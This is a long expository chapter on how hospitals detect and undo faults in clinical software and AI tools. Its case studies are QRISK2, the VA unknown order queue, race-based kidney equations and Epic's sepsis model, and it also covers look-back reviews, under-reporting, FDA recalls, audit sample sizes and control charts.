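None of these methods reliably catches a rule whose design was wrong from the start, because the test patients would reflect the designer's mistake and the number of firings would never change. A hospital can look for such faults by checking patients directly, for instance by calculating the share of people on amiodarone who have had a thyroid test in the past year. But analysts should not use the alert's drug list for that check. Wright and colleagues point out that hospitals also use these lists for quality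 reports, so a list that counts a nasal spray for dry eyes as a treatment for quitting smoking can both suppress the alert and make the report look better.

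## Why does an error take longer to undo than to make?

Staff at Brigham and Women's Hospital repaired the amiodarone rule the day after they discovered the fault. The repair restored the reminders but did not help patients who had already missed a thyroid test. To find patients affected by a fault, a hospital needs to search its past records, which is called a look-back review.

The software makes each error in moments, but people have to do most of the work of undoing it by hand. Staff first have to work out which patients a fault in the software could have affected. Someone with clinical training then reads their records and judges who received the wrong care and whether it harmed them. The hospital has to try to contact these patients, some of whom will have moved or died, and change their treatment where that can still help. It also has to correct the wrong entries in their records and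 reconsider later decisions that relied on those entries.

Detection time is the time from the start of a fault until someone recognizes it. Correction time runs from then until staff have found and treated the affected patients. Slow detection usually makes correction slower too, because staff have more records to search.

### How the work adds up

Suppose a tool makes 400 recommendations a day, 2% of them are wrong, and clinicians catch half of the wrong ones. Nobody recognises the fault for 180 days. (These figures are invented.) By then the tool has made 72,000 recommendations, of which 1,440 were wrong, and clinicians have missed 720 of the wrong ones.

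If the hospital can't tell which recommendations were wrong, it has to check all 72,000. At 100 charts a day, that takes 720 working days, or nearly three years. If staff can use the software's logs to isolate the 1,440 wrong outputs, the review takes about 15 days. In general,

review time = (r × D × f) ÷ k

where r is the number of recommendations a day, D the detection time in days, f the share of recommendations that staff must check, and k the number of charts they can check in a day. Without useful logs, f is 1, and each day of the fault creates four days of review.

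| Situation | Charts to check | Working days | Uncaught errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| No useful logs, detection after 180 days | 72,000 | 720 | 720 |
| Three times as many reviewers | 72,000 | 240 | 720 |
| Detection after 30 days | 12,000 | 120 | 120 |
| Logs narrow the search to a tenth | 7,200 | 72 | 720 |
| Logs isolate the wrong outputs | 1,440 | 15 | 720 |
| Detection after 30 days, and logs isolate the wrong outputs | 240 | 3 | 120 |

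Good logs shorten the review most, but only earlier detection reduces the number of errors that reach patients. Logs probably also make the review more accurate, because people miss more targets when targets are rare. Only one chart in a hundred contains an uncaught error in the full search, compared with half of the 1,440 isolated charts.

The hospital could also have detected this fault much sooner without clinicians catching any more errors. They were catching four wrong recommendations a day from the start. But if 100 clinicians shared the work, each caught one about every 25 days and could easily have dismissed it as a one-off. If they had all reported these errors to the same person, that person would have had 20 reports after five days.

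When reviewers can't isolate the errors using logs, they can still estimate how common errors are from a random sample. Checking 1,000 of the 72,000 charts takes ten days and would typically turn up about 20 wrong recommendations, which would put the error rate between roughly 1% and 3%. That may be enough to decide whether a full review is worthwhile, but the sample would include only about ten of the 720 uncaught errors.

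### QRISK2: seven years of unreliable scores

QRISK2 estimates a person's risk of a heart attack or stroke over the next ten years. English general practitioners (GPs) use it to help decide whether to offer a statin, a drug that lowers cholesterol. The company TPP built the calculator into SystmOne, its record system for GP practices, where it automatically filled in details from the patient's record.

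Some of those details were wrong or missing. TPP blamed missing clinical codes and mistakes in translating QRISK2's codes into the ones SystmOne used, according to Digital Health's *QRisk2 in TPP “fixed” but up to 270,000 patients affected* (2016). GPs avoided the fault if they cleared the form and typed in the details themselves, or if they used the online calculator.

TPP identified the errors in April 2016, but they could have affected scores since 2009, about seven years earlier. The UK's medicines and devices regulator, the MHRA, learned of the problem on 26 April and wrote to practices on 11 May, according to Management in Practice. Pulse's *Practices blocked from using CV risk tool on IT system following errors* reports that TPP switched the calculator off at the regulator's direction. By 9 June, about six weeks after the regulator learned of the problem, MHRA (2016) could confirm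 a repair.

Early reports underestimated the number of patients. Practice Index estimated about 50,000, based on lists of about 20 patients at each of 2,500 practices. In June, TPP put the number at 260,000 to 270,000, or about 100 patients at each of 2,600 practices. One team checking 100 charts a day would have needed more than ten years to review them all. Dividing the work among practices made it manageable, but GPs had to do it on top of their usual work.

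NHS England's letter to those practices (Geddes, *In full*) passed on advice from two national clinical directors on how to conduct the review. Practices were to start with patients not taking statins whose score had risen from below 20% to 20% or more, or who had a condition that calls for statins regardless of the score. Next came untreated patients whose score had risen from below 10% to between 10% and 20%, and then patients on statins whose score had fallen below 10%. A national data agency would trace patients who had moved to a practice with different software and send their old and new scores to their current GP.

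The new scores could identify patients who needed treatment now, but not those the fault had harmed. TPP calculated them from current data, so a patient's score might have risen from 9% to 12% only because the patient had grown older. The threshold for offering statins had also fallen from 20% to 10% in 2014, so a score of 12% instead of 9% would have made no difference to treatment in 2012 but could have led to a statin prescription in 2015.

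For some patients already taking statins, nobody could establish the right score, because the drug had lowered their cholesterol, one of the inputs to the calculation. The clinical directors suggested that GPs explain this and let the patient choose between continuing the drug and stopping it as a trial, with a new score each year.

The MHRA called the overall risk to patients low, and TPP expected most of the differences to be too small to change treatment. Neither published a count of heart attacks or strokes that correct scores might have prevented. A low average risk is compatible with serious harm to some people. Suppose 1% of the patients, about 2,650, wrongly went without a statin for three years. If each had a 2% yearly risk of a heart attack or stroke and statins would have prevented a quarter of these events, the fault caused about 40 of them. (Apart from the total number of patients,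 these figures are invented.)

### Lost orders at Veterans Affairs

On 24 October 2020, the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) hospital in Spokane, Washington, began using a new record system from Cerner. To order a scan or an appointment, a clinician had to choose a location from a list, which included some that the software could not match to that kind of order. If the clinician chose one of these, the software accepted the order but sent it to an "unknown queue" that hospital staff could not open.

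The queue handled orders and gave no advice, so it was not clinical decision support. But like physicians whose alert has stopped working, the clinicians had no sign that anything was wrong. A leader in VA's health service compared the queue to a post office hiding undeliverable mail behind a bush.

According to the VA Office of Inspector General's investigation, *The New Electronic Health Record’s Unknown Queue Caused Multiple Events* (2022), the first sign of trouble came four days after the launch, when a radiology technician reported lost orders because patients had asked why nobody had scheduled their scans. The next day, Cerner staff found more than 2,000 misdirected orders. But the software continued to misdirect orders, and by June 2021 the total had passed 11,000, of which 8,531 were for radiology.

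VA's health service began a clinical review in June 2021, eight months after the technician's report. Reviewers assessed 1,286 orders. The initial reading took more than 400 hours, and physicians spent almost 56 hours on a second reading of some orders. Hospital staff then spent an estimated 597 hours on their own review and on carrying out the orders. In total, the work took about 49 minutes per order. At that pace, one person can handle about ten orders in an eight-hour day, so the 100 charts a day in the example above would require ten people working full-time.

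The reviewers identified 149 cases of harm, two of them major, 52 moderate and 95 minor. In one of the major cases, a psychiatrist ordered a four-week follow-up visit for a homeless patient at risk of suicide, but the order went to the queue and nobody scheduled the visit. Six weeks after the first appointment, the patient called a crisis line with a plan to kill himself, and a hospital admitted him.

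Reviewers can find it hard to tell from a patient's chart how much harm a delay did. One patient with uncontrolled diabetes waited 14 months for an appointment at a diabetes clinic. Reviewers classified the case as minor, meaning that the delay caused no injury and required no extra care. But shortly before the appointment, the patient was newly diagnosed with kidney disease caused by diabetes. The delay may not have contributed, since such damage often develops over years, but the chart alone isn't enough to tell.

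Repairing the software also took a long time. Cerner removed the unmatched locations in September 2021 and added a warning for clinicians in February 2022. Until March 2022, VA staff could not produce their own list of the stranded orders and depended on a daily report from a Cerner employee. They then had to cancel and re-enter each order by hand. In June 2022, the official in charge of the new system told the inspectors that the queue held 28 orders on average, but they had found 522 across six medical centres that morning.

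VA's deputy secretary objected that orders usually go unfulfilled because of human error, such as data entry mistakes, and that VA OIG should not have counted the radiology orders. VA OIG answered that the software had let clinicians choose invalid locations and then reported the orders as successful, and that staff still had to deal with every radiology order. VA OIG is more convincing on human error, because the old system had warned clinicians about invalid orders and refused to accept them.

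### Giving back time on the kidney waiting list

A kidney's filtration rate is hard to measure, so laboratories estimate it from blood creatinine and the patient's age and sex. From 1999, a widely used equation also raised the estimate for Black patients by 21%, on the grounds that they had more muscle on average, which affects creatinine. A later equation raised it by 16%. Obayemi, Fonteh and colleagues (2026) call the claim about muscle a misconception without evidence in *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation*.

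In the United States, patients who are not yet on dialysis can start accumulating waiting time for a kidney transplant when their estimated kidney function falls to 20. If the 1999 equation gave a white patient an estimate of 18, it would give a Black patient of the same age and sex, with the same blood results, an estimate of 21.8. The Black patient could not start accumulating time until their kidneys got worse. Zelnick, Leca and colleagues (2021) studied 1,658 Black adults with kidney disease and found that patients reached the threshold sooner if the calculation left race out (*Association of the Estimated Glomerular Filtration Rate With vs Without a Coefficient*).

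The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which sets national transplant policy, banned the use of race in these estimates from 27 July 2022. The ban helped future patients, but patients already on the list were still credited with less waiting time than they should have had. From 5 January 2023, the network gave transplant programmes a year to search their lists for Black patients who would have qualified earlier and to apply for the missing time.

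Most programmes finished late in that year. By July 2023, only 12 of 232 had confirmed completing the work, according to an OPTN monitoring report. By the deadline, all 230 active programmes had. *1 Year Waiting Time Modification Monitoring Report* (Howell, 2024) counted 13,528 patients who had received additional time. The median gain was 1.7 years, and one patient gained 21 years. For comparison, the average wait for a kidney is three to five years (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

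A programme could complete its review and still leave many patients without extra time. At Northwestern Medicine in Chicago, Obayemi and colleagues followed 274 patients whom the national system had identified as candidates for it. Only 109 received any. Of the rest, 104 had no suitable laboratory results in the hospital's records, 26 had already had a transplant, 26 were no longer on the waiting list, and nine had died. The missing results may have existed elsewhere, since patients often have blood tests at emergency departments, other practices and independent laboratories.

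Programmes had to tell patients about the review, but not whether they qualified. *Monitor Ongoing eGFR Modification Policy Requirements* (Poff, 2025) proposed requiring programmes to tell patients whether they qualified and to write down which sources they search for old results. A patient who knows that the search found nothing can at least ask a former doctor for the records.

By June 2025, 21,119 candidates had been credited with a total of 51,061 years of waiting time, according to HCPLive's *How Rewriting Race-Based GFR Equations Changed Kidney Transplant Access* (2026). The policy was associated with 5.3 more transplants per 1,000 listings among Black candidates (95% confidence interval 3.5 to 7.0) and no significant change among others. This is good evidence that the credit made a practical difference, though the study compared rates before and after the policy rather than randomising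 patients. Obayemi and colleagues write that the credit undoubtedly saved lives, but they did not measure survival.

The count also leaves out people who had no place on the list to adjust, because they died before a doctor referred them or because a high estimate delayed their referral.

### Software faults and faulty designs

| | QRISK2 | VA unknown queue | Kidney equations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2009 | October 2020 | 1999 |
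| Recognition | April 2016 | First lost orders after four days | Official recommendation to drop race in 2021 |
| Known exposure | Up to 270,000 patients | More than 11,000 orders by June 2021 | 21,119 candidates credited by June 2025 |
| Harm established | No published count | 149 cases among 1,286 orders reviewed | 51,061 years of lost waiting time |
| Repair | About six weeks | Incomplete after 20 months | Ban on using race in July 2022 |
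| Look-back | Handed to practices in June 2016 | Began after eight months | First round took a year |

Of the three cases, only QRISK2 involved a software fault in the usual sense. The online calculator gave the right answer and SystmOne gave a different one, so anyone who compared the two could show that something was wrong. The kidney equations gave the results their designers intended, so they would have passed a regression test.

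Correcting a design requires people to agree that it is wrong. The two main American kidney organisations set up a task force in 2020, and in 2021 it recommended removing race from the equation used to estimate kidney function. Some specialists regarded the removal as an unscientific concession to campaigners, while others thought it was unscientific to treat race as a yes-or-no biological fact. The evidence did not point to a perfect replacement either, since Zelnick and colleagues found that the common estimates corresponded poorly to directly measured kidney function. Correction could not begin until the profession had settled on another equation, even though patients were waiting.

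Identifying patients was then simple in principle. A patient qualified if an old result was above 20 with the race adjustment and at or below 20 without it, but the old result was difficult to find.

The unknown queue also worked as designed. VA and Oracle Cerner insisted that it was not a coding error, and VA OIG accepted this but concluded that the design had still harmed patients. A hospital that reviewed past cases only after malfunctions would have missed both the stranded orders and the kidney patients.

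### How wrong entries spread

Another fault in VA's new record system affected hospitals that had never used it. When a clinician at a hospital with the new system prescribed a drug, the software sent the drug's code to a shared database, which hospitals still on the old system used to check new prescriptions for interactions and allergies. A programming error attached wrong codes to prescriptions filled by VA's mail-order pharmacies, according to VA OIG's *Electronic Health Record Modernization Caused Pharmacy-Related Patient Safety Issues Nationally* (2024). As a result, a physician at a hospital on the old system could prescribe a dangerous combination without getting a warning.

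Staff at an old-system hospital discovered the error on 31 March 2023, and Oracle repaired the software a week later, but the repair corrected only new prescriptions. Wrong codes from as far back as October 2020 stayed in the database. In November 2023, VA's pharmacy council reported that it had withdrawn a request for Oracle to resend the correct codes. The council decided to wait until the last prescriptions with wrong codes expired, in April 2024. About 120,000 patients had errors in their data, and about 67,000 of them had received care and prescriptions at old-system hospitals.

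While tracing the cause, VA found more missing, duplicated and incorrect entries. It could not tell which patients these affected, so it treated everyone with a prescription or an allergy recorded in the new system as at risk, about 250,000 people. It told hospitals still using the old system to have clinicians check these patients' drugs by hand, according to Healthcare Innovation's *VA OIG Finds Patient Safety Issues With EHR Pharmacy Transition*. In June 2023, a VA review team was still considering whether it was feasible to look back for patients who had been harmed. Letting wrong prescriptions expire removes them from the database with little work, but it doesn't help a patient who has already taken two drugs that should not be taken together.

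People can spread errors in much the same way when they start a note by copying the last one, including its mistakes. If each of the 720 uncaught errors in the example ended up in a note, and clinicians copied each into three later notes, the records would contain 2,880 wrong entries. Correcting only the originals would leave three-quarters of them in place. A physician who saw the same wrong diagnosis in four notes might also think it was well established, even though all four came from a single mistake.

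Notes written by AI can introduce errors, and some remain after a person has checked the draft, as with the speech-recognition notes. If a language model uses old notes to draft a new one, it may reword a mistake in them, so staff who search for the original phrase won't find the reworded version. When clinicians paste software's suggestions into the record, as they could at Penda, the text looks like their own judgement unless a log shows where it came from.

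### What shortens correction

The most useful preparation is to store, with each recommendation, the software version, the data it used, the result, and what the clinician did. After repairing a fault, programmers can run the corrected version on the stored data and list every patient whose result changes. With such a log, TPP could have calculated what each patient's score should have been at the time, instead of comparing an old score with one based on newer data. Staff can also use the log to identify and contact exposed patients.

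If the log also shows which recommendations clinicians followed, the hospital in the example can first check the 720 errors they missed, which would take about eight days. It should not ignore the other 720, because a physician can reject a wrong dose and still move partway towards it, as some did in the intensive care simulation.

This method works less well for language models. The corrected version's answer may differ because the fault is gone or only because the model words its advice differently each time. Often there is no single right answer to compare it with. Programmers could flag the cases where the advice changed most, but clinicians would still have to read many of them, so f in the formula would be much larger than the true error rate.

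Staged release, which means giving a tool to a small group first, limits harm only under certain conditions. Suppose the hospital recognises a fault once clinicians have reported 20 errors. If everyone uses the tool, that takes five days, in which the tool makes 40 wrong recommendations. If a tenth of clinicians use it, reports arrive a tenth as fast, so it takes 50 days and the tool still makes 40 wrong recommendations. But if the hospital recognises the fault at a scheduled review after 30 days, the tool will have made 240 wrong recommendations in a full release and 24 in a staged one. Staged release is therefore most valuable for harms that take time to appear.

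A staged rollout also requires managers to stop when a stage goes badly. A VA safety team identified pharmacy problems with the electronic health record system at Spokane in May 2021, and VA then introduced the system at four more sites before fixing all the problems. GAO's *VA Electronic Health Record Modernization* reports that VA deployed the system to 13 sites in 2026 and plans to continue at an accelerated pace. A faster schedule leaves less time to learn from one site before the next starts.

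Hospitals also need a way to switch a tool off, which staff should test before they need it. In the example, every day the tool stays on adds eight wrong recommendations and four uncaught errors. TPP could disable its calculator fairly safely because GPs could use the online version. Switching off VA's unknown queue would not have delivered the orders in it, and local hospital leaders firmly opposed removing it when asked. The test should therefore check what clinicians will do without the tool and whether anyone will still receive the orders and warnings it carried.

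## Why does institutional review lag behind automated decisions?

A tool that makes 400 recommendations a day makes about 12,000 between one monthly committee meeting and the next. Part of this lag is unavoidable, because a committee needs evidence before it acts and evidence takes time to collect. Much of the rest comes from shortages of staff, information and incident reports.

### Committees and queues

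A problem that turns up at a random time and needs a decision from a monthly committee waits half a month on average before the committee discusses it. If three such committees have to agree in turn, the average wait is a month and a half, even when each decides at its first meeting.

Committees also receive more proposals than they decide on. Business Wire's *New Report Finds Health Systems Overwhelmed by AI Demand* (2025), a press release, summarises interviews with leaders of more than 20 American health systems and a survey of how their committees operate. Most systems receive four to six proposals for AI tools a month, but half make fewer than three final decisions in that time. A committee that receives five proposals a month and decides on two adds 36 a year to its backlog.

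Extra meetings would help only if someone prepared the evidence for them. Two-thirds of the systems involve 15 or more people in this work, but over three-quarters have at most two full-time posts to run it. More than 60% of leaders said their resources were insufficient, particularly for local testing and ongoing monitoring. The release describes these as leading health systems, so smaller hospitals probably have even fewer resources.

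A large committee can act quickly when it has the information it needs. According to the American Hospital Association's *Avoiding Missteps* (2026), a 25-member committee at CommonSpirit Health, which runs 150 hospitals, swiftly dropped a supplier of note-writing software that could not meet its requirements on patient data. The committee could settle that question by asking the supplier, but finding out whether a model is accurate takes months of results. Extra members can't make up for missing information. The Mayo Clinic's large panel, for example, failed to recognise the isolation alert.

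Delays in checking tools already in use leave patients exposed to any faults, whereas a backlog of proposals at least keeps untested tools away from them. Digital Health Insights' *Health systems stood up AI governance for launch* (2026) reports that almost all health systems now have a working procedure for approving new tools, but checks are much weaker eighteen months after launch. When a vendor switches on AI features in a hospital's existing business software, the committee may never review them.

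### How many hospitals test their models

A model can work well in one hospital and badly in another, so each hospital needs to test it on its own patients. In a 2024 survey published by ASTP/ONC, the US government's office for health information technology, 71% of hospitals said they used predictive AI in their record system. The table shows how many of those hospitals tested their models. Bias here means that a model works less well for some groups of patients than for others.

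| Type of check | At least some models | All or most models | Did not know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 82% | 71% | 15% |
| Bias | 74% | 57% | 21% |
| Evaluation or monitoring after launch | 79% | 58% | 18% |

More than four in ten hospitals therefore could not say that they monitored most of their models after launch. Actual monitoring may be worse than this suggests. About half of hospitals responded, usually through the head of information technology, and the percentages don't measure how thorough the tests were. It is also unclear whether the percentages include hospitals that answered "don't know". If they don't, the share that had tested most models for accuracy would be about 60% rather than 71%.

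*Hospitals fall short evaluating AI biases, study suggests*, from Becker's Hospital Review, reports an earlier analysis in which 61% of hospitals with predictive models tested them for accuracy in 2023 and 44% for bias. These figures are lower than ASTP/ONC's for hospitals that tested any model that year (80% and 73%), probably because the analysis counted something different. They are close to ASTP/ONC's figures for hospitals that tested all or most of their models (63% and 44%). Testing of most models became more common between 2023 and 2024.

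Local testing was more common at hospitals that built their own models, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias*. Building and testing a model require similar skills, so hospitals that buy a model because they lack those skills are also less likely to discover that it doesn't work for their patients.

Responsibility is also often shared. In the 2024 survey, 74% of hospitals said more than one group was accountable for evaluating predictive AI, and a quarter named four. Several groups may catch more faults than one, provided each knows which checks it is responsible for.

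### Outcomes that arrive late

Even a well-staffed committee has to wait to learn what happened to patients. A complete test of a ten-year risk score like QRISK2 requires ten years of follow-up. Sepsis develops much faster, but researchers still have to collect records, analyse them and publish. *Early clinical evaluation of a vendor developed pediatric artificial intelligence sepsis model* covers a tool's use in two emergency departments from January 2021, but appeared in print only in October 2025.

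People also disagree about which patients had sepsis. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) applied three established definitions to the same 198,494 hospital encounters and counted 5,832, 3,881 and 2,366 cases. A review committee must agree on a definition before it can say how many cases its model missed.

### The Epic sepsis model

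Epic's sepsis model shows how these delays combine. The company released the first version in 2018, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it before anyone had published a large independent test. In June 2021, Wong, Otles and colleagues reported results from 27,697 patients in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*.

The usual measure of such a model is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with sepsis than to a randomly chosen patient without it. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Epic's fact sheet gave a range of 0.76 to 0.83. In Michigan the model achieved 0.63, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic’s widely used sepsis prediction model performs worse than claimed, research finds*.

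Epic and the Michigan researchers had tested different things. In Michigan Medicine's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, a member of the research team said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, which he considered too imprecise to be useful to clinicians. The Michigan researchers also left out scores that came after a clinician had intervened. This matters because the first version of the model used antibiotic orders as an input. A physician who orders antibiotics usually suspects an infection already, so a model that uses those orders can look accurate by flagging patients the physician has already identified.

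Later research was broadly consistent with the Michigan result. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* puts the model's pooled AUROC at 0.65 (95% confidence interval 0.61 to 0.70), with very large differences between hospitals. In TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*, an Epic spokesperson replied that most of the reviewed studies had tested first-generation models.

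Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022, which each hospital can train on its own patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested both versions on 227,091 encounters at four health systems. The new version did better at every site, with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one.

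The new version is better, but it still produces many false alarms. At a threshold that caught 60% of sepsis cases, its positive predictive value was between 13% and 26%. Over a 12-hour horizon, staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis.

The alert threshold that caught 60% of sepsis cases was 14 in Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold, it would have missed far more than 40% of its cases. The model's scores are also unreliable in the first hour if the patient has no blood count, and this alone excluded 30% of Michigan's sepsis cases from the test.

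The first independent test of the second version at several health systems came more than three years after its release, though a study limited to the emergency department had appeared in 2025. Hospitals have also been slow to switch. In August 2025, four years after the Michigan results, 95 organisations used the second version for live predictions and more than 100 still used the first. Training the new model locally takes work, which may explain some of the delay. Epic's reply about first-generation models is fair to its current product, but many patients were still receiving scores from the old one.

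Vendor secrecy contributed to the slow start. Outsiders could not inspect the model before hospitals adopted it, and even in 2026 Wong and colleagues cited a Microsoft Teams meeting with Epic staff as their source for the company's figures on the second version. Epic does give its customers full details of how it developed that version, according to Dutta and colleagues. Hospitals can still compare scores with outcomes, as the Michigan team did, but secrecy makes a poor result harder to predict, explain and correct.

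### Newer sepsis tools

Deaths have fallen with several newer tools, which matters more than a high AUROC. Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care*, studied the COMPOSER model in two San Diego emergency departments. *Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system* reports the result as a 17% relative reduction in hospital deaths from sepsis. The COMPOSER study compared 6,217 patients before and after the launch, so other changes during those years may account for some of the difference.

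Cleveland Clinic (2025), which has invested in Bayesian Health, credits the company's sepsis tool with an 18% relative reduction in mortality. According to Healthcare Dive, this figure compares patients whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours with patients whose alert nobody confirmed in that time. Clinicians may respond fastest when a case is easy to recognise or the ward is well staffed, so those patients might have done better even without the tool.

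The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, took almost 14 months to clear a Bayesian Health tool that was already in use. The FDA received the application in March 2025 and cleared the tool on 30 April 2026, according to its *510(k) Premarket Notification* (2026). Cleveland Clinic had announced a wider rollout seven months before the clearance.

The best evidence comes from a much simpler system, whose alerts followed a short bedside rule and used no machine learning. A randomised trial led by Yaseen Arabi in Saudi Arabia found that this electronic sepsis screening on hospital wards reduced deaths in hospital within 90 days, according to HealthDay's *Electronic Sepsis Screening Reduces 90-Day In-Hospital Mortality* (2024). Critical Care Reviews describes the design as a stepped-wedge trial, in which groups of wards start using the alerts at different times,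 in random order. The result shows that slow approval of an effective tool can lead to avoidable deaths. It doesn't show that Epic's model saves lives, and the four-system study was not designed to measure that.

### Errors that nobody reports

A hospital, like a single clinician, can dismiss an error as a one-off when many others have seen the same fault. ECRI (2026), a non-profit that investigates patient safety, says that no central system in the United States tracks how often clinical AI tools give wrong or misleading output, or how often that output reaches a patient. In August 2026 it published a survey of 124 people, mostly leaders in quality, safety, risk or compliance. In the past year, 31% had encountered an AI output that they believed was incorrect or misleading, 34% had not, and 35% were unsure. Nine percent said that an AI error had reached a patient or affected a decision about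 care.

Nine percent of the 124 respondents is about 11 people. ECRI does not say how it chose them, but even a random sample of that size would give a 95% confidence interval of roughly 4% to 14%. The figure is also a share of respondents, not of recommendations, so a respondent whose hospital had one error in a million outputs would count the same as one whose hospital had one in fifty. Nobody checked whether the outputs were wrong, and safety leaders mostly learn of errors from the clinicians who use the tools.

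The survey therefore can't show how common AI errors are. Its most useful result may be that 35% of respondents were unsure, because their job is to know about such errors.

ECRI published the survey along with a new pathway for reporting AI problems to its Problem Reporting Network, which has collected reports of device and technology problems since 1972. Any health care provider can report a suspected error for free and in confidence, including one caught before it reached a patient. ECRI's clinicians and engineers investigate each report and tell the sender what they found. If they identify a wider risk, they send a hazard report to manufacturers, hospitals and regulators.

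Pooling reports from many hospitals could expose faults that no single hospital would recognise, but it depends on people sending reports. TechTarget's *ECRI* (2026) cites data from the Office of Inspector General that about half of patient safety events go unreported. ECRI blames complicated reporting systems and staff fear of the consequences of reporting. The number of reports also doesn't show how widely a tool is used. If reports about a tool double, the tool may have got worse, or twice as many hospitals may be using it.

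Near misses are especially easy to overlook. Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* describes a Nevada nurse, Adam Hart, whose hospital's software flagged an elderly patient for sepsis. The charge nurse told him to start intravenous fluids, as the protocol required. Hart refused because the patient had a dialysis catheter and the fluid could have ended up in her lungs. A physician ordered a different treatment. If nobody files a report after such a case, the record shows only that the patient received appropriate care.

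### Recalls of AI devices

Recalls are the closest thing to a public count of failures, though they cover only FDA-authorised products. In *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026) followed 903 AI devices until August 2024. Manufacturers had recalled 43 of them (4.8%), and the median time from authorisation to recall was 458 days. If a fault was present from the start, that interval is the time it took to detect the fault plus the time the manufacturer took to act.

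The median covers only recalled devices, so it leaves out faults that nobody has found yet. Many of the devices were also new and had little time to fail.

Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, counted 182 recalls among 60 of 950 devices. Of these recalls, 43.4% came within a year of clearance, about double the rate for all devices cleared by the same route. At the end of the study, 108 recalls (59.3%) were still unresolved, 20 of them after more than three years. A spokesperson for the US health department told Healthcare Brew (2025) that the department could not confirm the study's numbers.

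Nearly all AI devices reach the market through the 510(k) process, which requires the manufacturer to show that a product is substantially equivalent to an existing one but does not require a prospective test on patients. Lee and colleagues think this process may miss early failures. They found that devices without reported clinical validation had higher odds of recall (odds ratio 2.8, 95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7).

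Ren and colleagues' raw figures are consistent with this. Manufacturers had recalled 7.8% of devices without a clinical performance study and 2.6% of devices with one. After the researchers adjusted for other differences between devices, the evidence for a link was much weaker. Hardware may explain part of the raw gap, since products that combine software with a device had far more recalls than software alone.

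*Development and Validation of Echocardiography Artificial Intelligence Models* cites a finding that only about 9% of FDA-approved AI models for health care came with a plan for surveillance after launch. With so little monitoring, a low number of recalls is weak evidence that a product is safe.

### How many cases an audit needs

Suppose a hospital knows that 2% of a tool's recommendations are wrong and wants to notice if the rate rises to 4%. Reviewers check a random sample of cases. The sample has to be large enough to satisfy two conditions: if the rate is still 2%, the hospital should raise a false alarm no more than 5% of the time, and if it has risen to 4%, the hospital should notice 80% of the time. With p₀ as the old error rate and p₁ as the new one, the number of cases is approximately

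n = [1.645 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))]² ÷ (p₁ − p₀)²

The numbers 1.645 and 0.842 are the normal-curve values for the 5% and the 80%. For a rise from 2% to 4%, the formula gives about 390 cases. The hospital would expect about 8 errors among them at the old rate and 16 at the new one, and would raise the alarm at 13.

| Error rate rises from 2% to | Cases needed | At 20 audits a month | At 100 audits a week |
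|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | About 1,400 | Nearly six years | 14 weeks |
| 4% | About 390 | 20 months | Four weeks |
| 10% | About 36 | Two months | Less than a week |

If the tool makes 400 recommendations a day, a rise in its error rate from 2% to 4% adds eight wrong ones daily. That comes to about 4,800 extra errors in 20 months, compared with about 220 in four weeks. If each audit takes ten minutes (another invented figure), doing 100 a week takes nearly half of one person's working time. That is manageable for one important tool, but two members of staff could not do it for fifty.

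The calculation is optimistic because it assumes that the hospital already knows the old error rate. If the hospital has to estimate both rates from samples of equal size, it needs about 900 cases from each period.

Model updates add to the lag. If the vendor changes the model once a year, a 20-month audit will end after the version it started with has been replaced. *Continual updating and monitoring of clinical prediction models* describes the extreme case, a model that changes with every new patient, so each version can be tested only on the next patient. The paper suggests monitoring accuracy as results come in.

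### Control charts

Control charts, which the Oregon researchers used for numbers of alerts, allow staff to check audit results every week or month without waiting for the full 390 cases. For a usual error rate p and n audits in each period, the chart flags any period in which the error rate exceeds

p + 3 × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n)

With 20 audits a month and a usual error rate of 2%, the chart's limit is 11.4%, so it takes three errors in a month to cross it. If the true rate doubled to 4%, the chart would flag the rise in only about one month in 23. With 100 audits a week, the limit is 6.2%, so it takes seven errors in a week to cross it, and the chart would take about nine weeks on average to flag the same rise.

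Nine weeks is longer than the four in the earlier calculation because the chart has a stricter limit. A hospital that checks every week has many more chances to raise a false alarm, and the stricter limit keeps false alarms to about one every five years.

A cumulative chart makes better use of weak evidence. To look for a rise in the error rate from 2% to 4%, staff add 0.69 to a running score for each wrong recommendation and subtract 0.02 for each right one, but never let the score fall below zero. (These changes are the natural logarithms of 4 ÷ 2 and 96 ÷ 98.) Right recommendations gradually cancel out occasional errors, while a lasting rise in the error rate slowly pushes the score up to a limit the hospital has chosen. But this method also needs a few hundred audits to detect a doubling, so it can't replace reviewers.

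A chart shortens the delay only if staff have agreed in advance what to do when a result on it crosses the limit. *SMART*, a proposed format for documenting clinical AI, gives an example plan. Staff review the model every quarter and must test it again if its AUROC falls below 0.72 or if the share of patients with the condition shifts by more than 10%.

### When treatment changes the outcome

All these methods assume that staff can tell afterwards whether the model was right. They often can for a drug dose, but it is harder to tell for a prediction, because it can prompt clinicians to prevent the event it predicted. Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, call these preventive actions confounding medical interventions.

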